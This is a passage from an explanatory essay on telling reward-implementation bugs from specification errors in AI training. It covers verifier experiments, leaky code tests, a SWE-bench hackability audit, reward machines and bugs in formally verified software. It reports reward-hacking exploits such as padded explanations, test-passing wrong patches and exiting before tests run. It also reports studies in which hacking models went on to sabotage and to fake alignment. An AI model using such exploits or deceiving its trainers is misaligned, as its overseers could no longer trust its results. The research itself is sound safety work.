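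One answer would be to build an adding machine and use its output to determine what the person meant. Kripke objects that machines break down. If a wire melts or a gear slips, the machine's answer is wrong only in relation to what the designer intended, and another designer might have wanted the gear to slip. Similarly, the overflow in Feldt's landing simulator ruined the calculation of the force on the aircraft, but programmers who write checksums, short codes for detecting damaged data, often rely on numbers rolling over in the same way.

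In *Miscomputation* (2013), Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero sort errors in computing systems by the level at which they arise, which can be the system's stated purpose, design, algorithm, code or execution. If a programmer correctly codes the wrong algorithm, the code matches the algorithm but not the design. Calling something a bug therefore means comparing two levels, and many disagreements about bugs arise because people don't state both. Box surfing is consistent with the simulator's definition of movement but not with the physics that the definition imitates.

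In 2016, a dispute involving a large sum of money arose over whether code can contain a bug if it is its own specification. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a ledger shared among many computers. Its published terms gave the program's code priority over any explanation of it. Members could leave the fund and take their share. The program transferred a departing member's share before cancelling that member's stake, and in between it ran some of the member's own code. In June, an attacker supplied code that repeatedly requested the same transfer during that interval, and about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, left the fund.

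In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was a legitimate use of the program because the code allowed it and the code was the contract. Most Ethereum users disagreed. In July they adopted a change to the ledger that returned the money, while a minority continued the unchanged ledger as Ethereum Classic.

The letter's argument is the strict version of the view that SWE-bench's tests are their own specification. If the code is the design, the two can't differ, and an implementation bug is impossible. A natural reply is that designers leave evidence of their intentions, sometimes in the code itself. The DAO's program canceled a departing member's stake, but too late, and this step would be pointless if members were free to withdraw the same share repeatedly. Function names, comments, tests and early drafts can provide similar evidence.

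The DAO's investors may still have agreed to accept whatever the code did, but such an agreement concerns what they owed one another, and a contract can bind people even if it contains a mistake. A team that trains an AI system has made no such agreement with it, so the team can call a departure from its plan a bug and fix it.

When the designers never considered a case, there is no evidence to show whether an error lies in the implementation or the specification. One example is the sorting checker with its loop corrected but its rule still "the output is in ascending order". Python has a special value for undefined results, nan ("not a number"), and any test of whether nan is larger or smaller than a number returns false. The checker rejects a list only if it finds an item larger than the next one, so it accepts both [3, nan, 1] and [1, nan, 2].

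The designer may never have thought about nan, but [3, nan, 1] is not in ascending order because 3 comes before 1, so the code has a bug. It is unclear whether [1, nan, 2] satisfies the rule. If someone asks the designer now, the designer will have to make a new decision rather than report an old one. Kripke's sceptic would say that the rule doesn't settle [3, nan, 1] either. Engineers can usually ignore this objection, since everyone who understands the rule would apply it to that list in the same way.

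### A procedure for diagnosis

Teams can diagnose most exploits by checking whether the behaviour maximises the written reward, recomputing the reward independently from the design, and then asking the designer what the code was meant to do.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows why the behaviour is a good place to start. It describes a teaching program of the same name in which an agent learns to cross a grid of 25 squares. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal, which is eight steps away, and loses 0.1 points for every earlier step. If it falls into either of two pits, it loses 10 points and the run ends. Students can change these numbers. With the reward for a pit set to +5, the agent learned to go to a pit in all ten of Jueng's training runs. Jueng admits to first mistaking this for reward hacking.

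The pit is not the best choice under the edited reward. The discount γ is 0.95 and the nearest pit is four steps away, so if R is the reward for falling in, the two routes have these values:

Goal: 10γ⁷ − 0.1(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) = 6.38

Pit: Rγ³ − 0.1(1 + γ + γ²) ≈ 0.857R − 0.285

With R = 5, the pit is worth 4.0, less than the goal. The agent settles for it because it is close and because falling in ends the run before the agent can discover the goal. The pit becomes the better choice only when R exceeds 7.774. At R = 20 it is worth 16.86, and an agent that heads for it has learned the optimal behaviour under that reward.

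Jueng calls the +5 case an exploration failure rather than misspecification. Jueng is right about the best policy, but the edit still caused the problem, because the agent learns to reach the goal when the pits carry a 10-point penalty. The check shows that better exploration could solve the problem without changing the reward, but not that the reward is free of errors.

The result also depends on the discount, which many people would regard as a training setting rather than part of the reward. With discounting, the pit is worth 7.43 at R = 9, more than the goal. A designer who adds up the points without discounting gets 9.3 for the goal and 8.7 for the pit, so the reward looks sound.

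The grid is small enough that Jueng could calculate the best policy exactly. Nobody can do this for a language model that writes software, but a team can use the same reward code to score an example of the intended behaviour, such as a human's solution. If the example scores higher than the system's behaviour, training probably stopped too early. If it scores lower, the reward favours the wrong behaviour, as it clearly did in CoastRunners, where the boat outscored human players.

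In the second check, someone who hasn't read the reward code writes a new version from the design and runs it on recordings of the behaviour. The recordings need to include the raw facts, because a recalculation that took its forces from Feldt's simulator would have repeated the false zero. If the two versions give different rewards, there is probably an implementation bug, although two programmers can also interpret a vague design differently. If they give the same rewards, the fault is more likely to be in the rule, or in an environment that the rule's author misunderstood.

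Minecraft's phantom items show why this check is worthwhile even if the first one points to poor training. An agent that crafts real items can use them to make better tools and reach rarer materials, so over a whole game it earns much more than one that relies on the glitch. The glitch is therefore a poor strategy under the written reward, and an agent that relies on it has explored badly. Dharna and colleagues suggest that a model abandons it after succeeding often enough at the later steps. But if the designers meant to reward crafting, the reward also has a bug, which a recount based on the game's crafting events would expose because the game doesn't count phantom items as crafted.

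The designer's answer is most useful after these checks, when the team can ask about a specific disagreement. To learn about the designed reward, the team can ask, "What did you mean the code to return here?" The question "Should this behaviour earn reward?" is about the intended reward instead, and almost any designer who has just watched an exploit will say no. It is safer to ask about the code before revealing the score, and to compare the answer with anything the designer wrote before training began.

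Some designers won't have a single answer, as the two descriptions of box surfing suggest. Others will say they never considered the case. If their rule doesn't settle the case, the team should record the change as a new decision rather than a bug fix, so that nobody later thinks the code was always meant to work that way.

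## Whether the kind of error changes what a system learns

A training algorithm receives only the implemented reward, so whether an error is an implementation bug or a specification error does not directly affect training. Suppose one team makes a specification error by deciding that its sorting checker should ignore the last pair of numbers, and another team's programmer accidentally introduces a bug that skips the same pair. The two checkers return the same reward for every submission, so training produces the same model, other things being equal.

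The kind of error could still matter indirectly. Bugs might tend to distort rewards differently from badly chosen rules, for example by rejecting good answers instead of accepting bad ones. A language model may also recognise some exploits as cheating from its earlier training. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models explicitly reason about what the grader will reward.

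### An exact verifier and seven degraded versions

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares faulty verifiers with one that is correct by construction. The task uses a simulated security gate that allows or blocks an action by an AI agent. The gate checks ten features of the request, such as the user's role and any earlier violations, and applies the first rule that matches. The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

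There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features account for each decision. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the decision the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

The exact verifier scores an explanation on precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall, R, is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The reward is 2PR / (P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. If three features make up the only minimal reason, an explanation that cites exactly those three earns 1. One that adds five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, and earns 0.55.

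Each degraded verifier corrupts one stage of this calculation:

| Degraded verifier | What it does |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | Rewards the right decision and ignores the reasons |
| Sufficiency | Rewards citing enough features to fix the decision, with no penalty for extra ones |
| Recall only | Leaves precision out of the formula |
| Extraction noise | Misreads whether each feature was cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30% |
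| Coarse taxonomy | Cannot tell apart features in the same group |
| Stale policy | Lacks one of the gate's rules |
| Language model judge | Uses a language model instead of a fixed program to find the cited features |

The team trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. After initial training on example explanations, it scored 0.731 on gates kept out of training. In each of 150 further steps, it wrote eight explanations of one decision, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. With the exact verifier, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905, averaging 0.871.

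With the sufficiency verifier, two runs ended at 0.667 and 0.639, both worse than at the start, although the verifier reported 0.940 for the first. The model had learned to pad its explanations, citing about eight features on average by the end of training. The recall-only verifier also led to padding. The outcome-only verifier gave nearly every explanation full marks, so the eight explanations usually tied, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

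The stale policy did no clear harm. The verifier with this error scored explanations 0.3 to 0.4 too low by the end of training, but the two runs still reached 0.875 and 0.840. Subtracting 0.3 from every score lowers the group's average by 0.3, so each explanation's score relative to the average stays the same. Training goes wrong mainly when the verifier ranks a worse explanation above a better one. The coarse taxonomy rarely caused this either. It lowered the result by 0.027 in one run and by 0.065 in the other, and the second drop is slightly larger than the 0.05 that the team considered harmless.

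### Kind, direction and ranking

Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier prefers the worse of two test explanations, counting a tie as half. A perfect verifier has a ranking error of 0, and a coin toss has 0.5. They also recorded whether each verifier scored the test explanations too high or too low on average. The table adds the most natural classification of each fault. The loss is 0.871 minus the final true score, with one figure for each run:

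| Degraded verifier | Likely kind of error | Direction | Ranking error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Specification | Too high | 0.209 | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Recall only | Specification | Too high | 0.193 | 0.179 |
| Outcome only | Specification | Too high | 0.453 | 0.158 |
| Coarse taxonomy | Either | Too high | 0.036 | 0.027, 0.065 |
| Noise, 5% | Implementation | Too low | 0.080 | 0.051 |
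| Noise, 15% | Implementation | Too low | 0.192 | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Noise, 30% | Implementation | Too low | 0.351 | 0.230 |
| Stale policy | Implementation | Too low | 0.066 | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Language model judge | Implementation | Too low | 0.090 | 0.006 |

A designer could easily choose to reward only correct decisions, or to reward sufficiency, which Arunkumar and colleagues describe as a standard measure in research on explanations. The noise, the outdated policy and the judge's misreadings look more like bugs, because the software misapplies a formula that the designer still wants. The coarse taxonomy could be deliberate or accidental. The classification depends on how each fault arose. For example, the recall-only verifier would contain a bug if a programmer had dropped the precision term by mistake.

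All the clear specification errors in the table are too generous and all the clear bugs are too harsh, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of its direction. Neither predicts the loss very well. The loss ranges from zero to 0.230 for the bugs and from 0.027 to 0.232 for the generous verifiers. Ranking error predicts it better. The sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise differ in both kind and direction, but they have similar ranking errors and similar average losses, 0.218 and 0.208.

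Arunkumar and colleagues nevertheless report that generous errors do 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. They fitted the formula

loss ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the ranking error and u is the share of training steps that changed the model. The slope β was 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for harsh ones. This compares the damage per unit of ranking error that reaches the model, and the generous verifiers reached it less often. The sufficiency runs changed the model in 55% and 66% of steps, while the noise runs changed it in every step. Leaving u out and refitting the same 13 runs gives slopes of about 0.60 for generous errors and 0.76 for harsh ones. The outcome-only run is largely responsible for this reversal, and without it the generous slope is about 1.0. The result therefore shows that generous errors can do their damage in fewer updates, but not that they do 2.3 times as much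 damage over a whole run.

The direction of an error also depends on which answers a team checks. The language model judge scored the model's early explanations too high, at 0.884 against a true score of 0.731, but scored the test explanations too low. Arunkumar and colleagues at first expected the model to exploit the judge, but the model did not.

The size of the damage didn't replicate. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and varied the model and settings, the sufficiency verifier caused a loss in all ten comparisons, but the losses were only 0.017 to 0.096. The ratio of the generous slope to the harsh slope was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trained parameters didn't explain the smaller losses. The team therefore claims only that generous errors have the steeper slope, not that the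 ratio has a particular value.

The table's match between bugs and harshness does not hold in other cases. Ray's buggy verifiers were far too generous. The sign error in the GPT-2 project reversed the ranking of equally fluent texts, which is worse than any ranking error in the table. Specification errors can also be harsh, as when SWE-bench's tests reject a good repair because it lacks a particular function name.

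### Generous tests that did little harm

While Arunkumar and colleagues created their faults on purpose, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used faults already present in the tests for MBPP, a published collection of short Python problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+ adds about 105 more. Zhang trained two groups of models on the same 250 problems, using the original tests to reward one group and only the extra tests to reward the other. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, starting from a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question and the criterion for an answer before collecting the data.

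The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward in training than the other group. On 292 new problems, which Zhang scored with extra tests for both groups, they were 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Zhang had set 1.5 points as the largest gap that would count as harmless. Both groups improved on the starting model. The experiment could easily have missed a true gap of less than 1.5 points, so it limits how large the harm could be but doesn't rule it out.

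The original tests rewarded wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled answers from the starting model to find problems with weak tests. On those problems, 45.9% of the rewarded answers in training failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. A correct program can fail an extra test, because some extra tests are faulty or use invalid inputs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (interval 36.4% to 60.5%).

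The share of rewarded answers that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training, or in 800-step runs with two other models, although for one of those the statistical test would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. The small model of training described earlier predicts that a common false positive will crowd out correct answers, but it assumes one problem and a fixed list of answers. Zhang's models wrote varied programs, and in the largest persistent group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly let existing mistakes through and did not teach new ones.

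The effect on new problems whose original tests were also weak is unclear. The models trained on the original tests did 1.60 points worse on these problems in the main experiment, but with another starting model they did 1.39 points better.

Zhang's false positives are specification errors if the rule was that a program must pass MBPP's tests, since the software applied those tests correctly. Like the sufficiency verifier's errors, they give undeserved reward, but they did far less harm. One likely reason is that padding works on every request, whereas a wrong program that passes one problem's tests gets no reward on the next. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the padding carried over to real access policies the model had not been trained on. This explanation is tentative because the two experiments used different models and tasks, but it suggests checking whether a single habit can exploit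 a given flaw across many tasks.

### Wrong fixes in training data

Zhang's experiment answers a question left open by Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, which measures how often coding environments reward wrong repairs but makes no claim about what training on them does. Rajan asked AI models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by writing patches that pass the tests without fixing the reported problem. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the project's own fix:

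| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Difference shows on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends heavily on the attacker, not only on the tests. The first version of the audit reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered this after finding that the supposed exploits for three tasks were the correct fixes.

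Because an attack shows only what the tests would allow, not what a model learns from in training, Rajan also checked attempts that had passed their tests and that developers had used as training data. Of 873 patches used to train the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B, 19.4% differed from the reference fix on a case that the bug report describes. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong and the other differences harmless or unclear. The corresponding rate was 5.4% in a second data set, R2E-Gym, and 2.3% in a third, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. No person labelled these cases, and two AI reviewers agreed only moderately about the first set.

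The audit covers both kinds of error without separating them. One wrong patch exploited an incomplete rule by handling only the exact path that the test checked. In two other tasks, the tests checked only unrelated work from the same upstream change, so a patch that ignored the bug report got full reward. As with SWE-bench's SymPy task, this mismatch could be an implementation bug.

Rajan also compared the results of 134 systems on SWE-bench. Their solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass in any way, so most of it probably reflects how easy the tasks are to pass.

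Fixing lenient tests can make them too strict. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the exploits, 61.9% of those with a clear result also rejected the correct fix.

Some faults appear only during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a team that audited its environments before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. The SWE-Gym environment let the model find the original fix in the project's history, and R2E-Gym included problems with empty descriptions.

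### When a model recognises the exploit

Training on a flawed reward can also affect behaviour outside the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, studied models that learned to exploit coding environments from the company's real training. According to *Avalon-M1*, these models went on to misbehave more widely, including by sabotage and by pretending to share their trainers' aims. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute, followed up the finding.

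Both accounts attribute the change to reward hacking in general and don't divide the exploits into implementation bugs and specification errors, so the result gives no reason to think one kind of error is more dangerous than the other.

Zhang's false positives may be less likely to spread in this way, because they "lack the cheating semantics" of the Anthropic exploits. A model would probably recognise stopping the tests from running as cheating, but not making a mistake that a weak test fails to catch. Zhang didn't test whether this difference matters.

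Some evidence suggests that models can recognise a flaw before they consistently exploit it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured whether models in training could judge their own correctness, recognise what the reward actually measured, and reason about exploiting it. These abilities appeared before sustained hacking and rose along with misbehaviour outside coding. The link with misbehaviour is a correlation, and the study covered only coding tasks with known exploits.

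An exploit can look like cheating whether it relies on an implementation bug or a specification error. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and two ways to cheat. A program could exit before the tests ran, which exploits an implementation bug in the harness. It could also recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs, which exploits a specification error if the rule is to pass the tests. The control environment removed all these flaws at once, so comparing the two environments can't show which kind of error had more effect. Before this training, some of the models had been trained on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good values, but this did not prevent wider misbehaviour.

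*SimHack* (2026) cites an Anthropic study by Qi, Wright and colleagues, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). A model that sought reward for its own sake would have little reason to favor one kind of error over the other, since exploiting either would raise the implemented reward.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the kind of error by keeping the reward and the available exploits fixed and changing only the rule stated in the prompt. One group of models would be told that a program must pass the listed tests, and the other that it must solve the problem for every valid input. Returning memorised outputs would break only the second rule. If the groups exploited the tests equally often but later behaved differently on other tasks, the difference would come from how the models understood the rule, because their rewards would have been the same.

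## Which implementation bugs a weaker language prevents

Teams usually write rewards in a general-purpose language such as Python, which can express any computation, but few rewards need that range. A *weaker specification language* can express fewer computations, so some implementation bugs are impossible to write in it and software can find others before training starts. The remaining bugs can still be written in the weaker language, or they move into the code around the reward.

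### The rule of least power

The case for weaker languages comes partly from the design of the Web. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, described a principle of least power in 1998, and a technical group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets the Web's standards, later approved a version of it. That version, *The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006), advises anyone publishing on the Web to choose the least powerful language that suits the purpose.

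They argue that the more a language can compute, the harder it is to tell what a program in that language does. If a weather report is a plain table of data, other software can find the temperatures, average them or plot them. If a Java program draws the same report, you generally have to run it to find out what it shows.

Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn mainly wanted to make information reusable, but they add that less powerful languages are usually easier to secure. They also warn that people who choose a language that is too limited end up with clumsy workarounds.

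In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argue for weaker languages mainly on security grounds. Their approach, language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a language and requires the program to have a component that recognises exactly that language. Many attacks use inputs that the programmer wrongly assumed the program would reject. The more computation an input can set off, the more an attacker can do with such a mistake. Sassaman and colleagues therefore adopt the slogan "Starve the Turing beast" and treat computing power as a privilege to grant sparingly.

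Training puts a verifier in a similar position, because a model can learn from any submission that the verifier wrongly accepts. However, the security argument is about the format of the submissions, not the language the reward is written in. A team can require a tool call to contain only a few fixed JSON fields, but it can't restrict a sorting program this way, because the submission has to be a program. Using a weaker language for the reward itself limits the mistakes that the person writing the reward can make.

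### What software can find out about a program

A question is *decidable* if some procedure always finishes and answers it correctly for every input. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that it is undecidable whether a program has a given property if that property depends only on what the program computes, and some programs have it while others don't.

"Returns 1 for at least one submission" is a property of this kind. To see why it is undecidable, suppose that a tool could always detect it. Take any program P and write this reward:

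```
def reward(output):
    P()
    return 1
```

The reward returns 1 if P finishes and never returns anything if P runs forever. The tool would therefore show whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Nor can any tool always determine whether two rewards are equivalent, because comparing this reward with one that always returns 1 would also show whether P finishes.

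Rice's theorem implies that a tool that accepts any Python program must sometimes fail to answer questions about what the program does, or answer them wrongly. Some programs are still easy to understand. Anyone can see what a program that prints "2+2" will do, as Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn point out, and existing tools prove useful facts about many real programs.

Finite-state machines are much easier to analyse. Such a machine has a fixed number of states and reads one event at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the event. To find which states it can reach, a tool lists the starting state, adds every state that one event can lead to from a listed state, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. To compare two machines, the tool feeds them the same events and records which pairs of states they can reach. A machine with 10 states and one with 12 have only 120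 such pairs, so the search must end.

Forbidding endless loops would not make equivalence decidable. Programmers often describe nested structures, such as brackets within brackets, with context-free grammars. A procedure can always determine whether a text fits such a grammar, but as Sassaman and colleagues note, no procedure can determine for every pair of context-free grammars whether they allow the same texts. Equivalence is decidable for the more restricted deterministic grammars.

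### A reward machine for delivering coffee

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to write rewards as finite-state machines. The method was meant to help agents learn faster, not to prevent bugs. An agent normally sees only the numbers that a reward function returns, but the person who wrote the function could also show the agent how it works. For example, an agent that knows a task has two stages can learn each stage separately.

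A *simple reward machine* consists of a set of states U, a starting state u₀, a set of final states F and two functions. At each step the machine receives σ, the set of events that have just occurred. The function δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next state, and δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward, which is a fixed number. A separate *labelling function* maps what the agent did in its environment to the events that occurred.

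In one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' examples, a robot earns 1 for bringing coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The version below adds a penalty for breaking a decoration:

| State | Events | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Decoration broken | End | −1 |
| No coffee | Coffee collected, no decoration broken | Coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Neither | No coffee | 0 |
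| Coffee | Decoration broken | End | −1 |
| Coffee | Office reached, no decoration broken | End | 1 |
| Coffee | Neither | Coffee | 0 |

The fixed numbers in the last column matter because Toro Icarte and colleagues' general definition lets each state output a reward function instead of a number. That function can be anything that depends only on the latest step, so a programmer could put an ordinary Python reward inside a machine with a single state. The result would count as a reward machine but would be no easier to analyse than the Python code.

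The restriction also limits which rewards a designer can express. For example, a reward machine can't keep an unbounded count of a robot's visits to a room. Researchers have proposed more expressive versions. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory that can grow without limit but gives access only to the latest item. For pushdown machines that only accept or reject their input, equivalence is still decidable if the machines are deterministic, but not otherwise. A designer who wants a more expressive reward therefore needs to know which checks it would rule out.

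### Bugs that disappear, show up or survive

Writing the coffee reward as a table of constants affects common programming mistakes in three ways:

| Bug | In a simple reward machine |
|---|---|
| Endless loop | Impossible to write |
| Changing a file or the submission | Impossible to write |
| Running part of the submission as code | Impossible to write |
| Missing case | Detectable by trying every combination of events |
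| Overlapping cases | Detectable by trying every combination of events |
| Reward that no behaviour can earn | Often detectable by searching from the starting state |
| Changed meaning after a refactor | Detectable by comparison with the old version |
| Wrong sign or constant | Survives |
| Wrong threshold | Survives, usually in the labelling function |

The first three bugs disappear because the machine can only look up a row, change state and output a number. The same limit would rule out a grader that runs an agent's answer as code, a bug BenchJack found in AgentBench. It would not stop a submission from overwriting the stored verdict, because that happens in the harness.

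Suppose the author writes the delivery row as "office reached" and forgets to add "no decoration broken". If the robot reaches the office and breaks a decoration in the same step, one row adds 1 to the reward and another subtracts 1. The table has three events, so a tool can find this conflict by trying only eight combinations in each state. In Python, the author would probably write a chain of conditions, and the program would silently use whichever matching condition came first.

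A decidable property can still take a lot of computation to check. Twenty events have about a million combinations and forty have about a trillion, so a tool for large machines needs a more efficient method than trying them all.

Suppose instead that the author makes a mistake in the second row, so that collecting coffee leads back to "No coffee". The robot can then never earn the delivery reward, and a search from the starting state will show that no events lead to "Coffee". The search can still miss some unreachable rewards, because it assumes that any combination of events might occur. For example, it would find a path to the delivery reward in a correct table even if the real office were locked.

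### A reversed sign in the coffee machine

Suppose a programmer reorganises the table and accidentally changes the fourth row's reward from −1 to 1. Once the robot has coffee, it earns as much for breaking a decoration as for delivering the coffee. Suppose also that the nearest decoration is three steps away, the office is eight steps away and the discount factor is 0.95. Breaking the decoration is then worth 0.95² = 0.90 and delivery is worth 0.95⁷ = 0.70, so the best policy is to collect the coffee and break the decoration.

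The altered table is still a valid reward machine. In each state, exactly one row applies for each combination of events, and the robot can reach every reward. The language does not require a penalty for breakages.

The tool finds the mistake by comparing the table with the earlier version. It starts with both machines in "No coffee", where the rewards match for all eight combinations. It then compares them in "Coffee", where the rewards differ for the four combinations that include a broken decoration. After these 16 comparisons, the tool can report a short example in which the robot collects coffee and then breaks a decoration. The old machine gives −1 for this, and the new one gives 1.

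If the sign was already wrong in the first version, the two machines agree and the comparison shows no difference. Examining the table alone can't reveal the error either, because the designer might have wanted a table that rewards breakages.

Someone has to supply a second statement of the designed reward. If a colleague independently writes another machine from the design, the tool can compare the two on every possible sequence of events, not just on recorded runs. The designer could also state a rule, such as "breaking a decoration never earns a positive reward", for a tool to check against every row. Neither method detects a misunderstanding that affects both statements.

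### The GPT-2 formula and the case for ordinary tests

A refactor reversed the sign of OpenAI's GPT-2 reward. An equivalence check could have covered only part of that reward, even though the refactor seems an ideal case for one. The designed reward was r − βk, where r is the learned score and βk is the penalty for moving away from the original model.

A finite-state machine with constant rewards can't compute this formula, but a small language that only adds, subtracts and multiplies named quantities can. Equivalence is decidable in such a language, because a tool can multiply out both formulas and compare the terms. If a programmer rewrites the reward as −(βk − r), it expands to r − βk and the tool accepts the change. If the new version is −(r + βk), it expands to −r − βk and the tool reports that the sign of r has changed. This check assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers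 slightly.

Nobody wrote down a rule for the learned score r, so it can't be translated into a weaker language. The formula can only refer to r by name. A correct formula would therefore pass the check even if faulty code outside it returned −r, or if the training code lowered the reward instead of raising it. OpenAI hasn't said exactly where the reversal occurred, so it isn't clear that the check would have caught it.

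Ordinary tests would also have caught this bug, with less effort. The correct and faulty formulas differ by 2r, so any saved example with a nonzero score would have given a different reward after the refactor. A test that runs the whole program would cover the reward model as well as the formula. A weaker language adds little to such tests when an error affects almost every input.

A weaker language helps more with errors that affect rare cases. A programmer might test the coffee reward with one run in which the robot delivers the coffee, one in which it breaks a decoration on the way to collect the coffee, and one in which it does neither. The reward with the reversed sign passes all three tests, because the error appears only when the robot breaks a decoration while carrying coffee.

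A fourth test would find the error, and a careful programmer might well think of it. But the table shows every case, so the programmer can test each row and know that nothing is missing. A Python function with the same purpose might contain a counter that changes the reward after a thousand steps, and no number of shorter tests would rule this out.

A team may be able to get much of this advantage without a new language. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn accept that simple idioms in a powerful language may be clear enough. The table for the coffee example could be a list of constants in a Python file, with a few lines of code to look up the right row. The team could check the list the same way it would check a reward machine, as long as no other code changes the reward.

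### Bugs in the code that reports events

The coffee machine relies on its labelling function to detect when the robot has broken a decoration. Suppose the function should report a breakage whenever the robot comes within 30 centimetres of a vase, but a programmer types 3 centimetres. Most breakages then go unreported, so the robot can knock over vases on its way to the office and still earn 1, even though the table passes every check.

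Turning the sorting checker into a reward machine also moves its first bug into the code that detects events. The machine needs only a "drop" event, which occurs when a number is smaller than the one before it, and an event for the end of the list. It gives a reward of 1 at the end if there has been no drop. The machine's table is so simple that a mistake in it is unlikely, but other code has to compare the numbers and report the drops. If that code's loop stops one number early, as in the original checker, [1, 3, 2] still gets full reward.

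The repaired rule also requires the output to contain exactly the input's numbers. A finite-state machine can't check this for lists of any length, because it would have to store how many times each number occurs. The programmer could have the labelling code do the comparison and output a single event, "correctly sorted", for which the machine gives a reward of 1. But then the labelling code would compute the whole reward, and the machine would only guarantee that the last step is correct.

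A false event can also come from the environment. The NetHack agent hallucinated until some monster looked like the Oracle. Even a flawless reward machine would have rewarded the agent for this if its labelling function relied on the display.

### Bugs around verified software

Studies of formally verified software show that errors often turn up at such boundaries. To verify a program, a team writes a precise specification and a proof that the code meets it, and a computer checks the proof. Like using a weaker language, verification makes one part of a system far more reliable than the code around it.

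Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once |
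| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could cause IronFleet's tools to approve an incorrect program |
| Shim layer, which connects verified code to the operating system and network | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and crashed when it didn't |

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, which are the rules the computers use to coordinate. Fonseca and colleagues had looked specifically for protocol bugs during a study of more than eight months. They also reviewed known bugs in similar unverified software and found many protocol errors, even in mature systems. The proofs therefore seem to have kept bugs out of the parts of the systems they covered.

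Some bugs in the shim layer closely resemble flaws in a test harness. In Verdi, a client could hide a second command inside the name of a piece of data, and the server would carry it out. The code at the boundaries was typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of the unverified software each system relied on. Fonseca and colleagues wrote testing tools that focused on this code and detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A team that uses a reward machine could likewise focus its tests on the labelling function.

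These were three research prototypes, and the study concentrated on source code and specifications, so it may have missed bugs elsewhere. A different kind of test on the C compiler CompCert gave similar results. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor, and CompCert's developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. Researchers tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results.

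By 2011 they had reported 325 bugs across all the compilers. In CompCert, they found six bugs that gave wrong results in the front end, an early stage of translation that the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. They found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, though they found some in those stages of every other compiler in the study.

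CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end. The researchers then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no program that it translated wrongly. Developers can therefore extend a proof to cover unverified parts of a system as people find bugs there. This is harder for a reward's labelling function if it has to interpret camera images or ordinary prose, because a proof would need an exact definition of what the function should recognise.

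### Unchecked proofs in Lean

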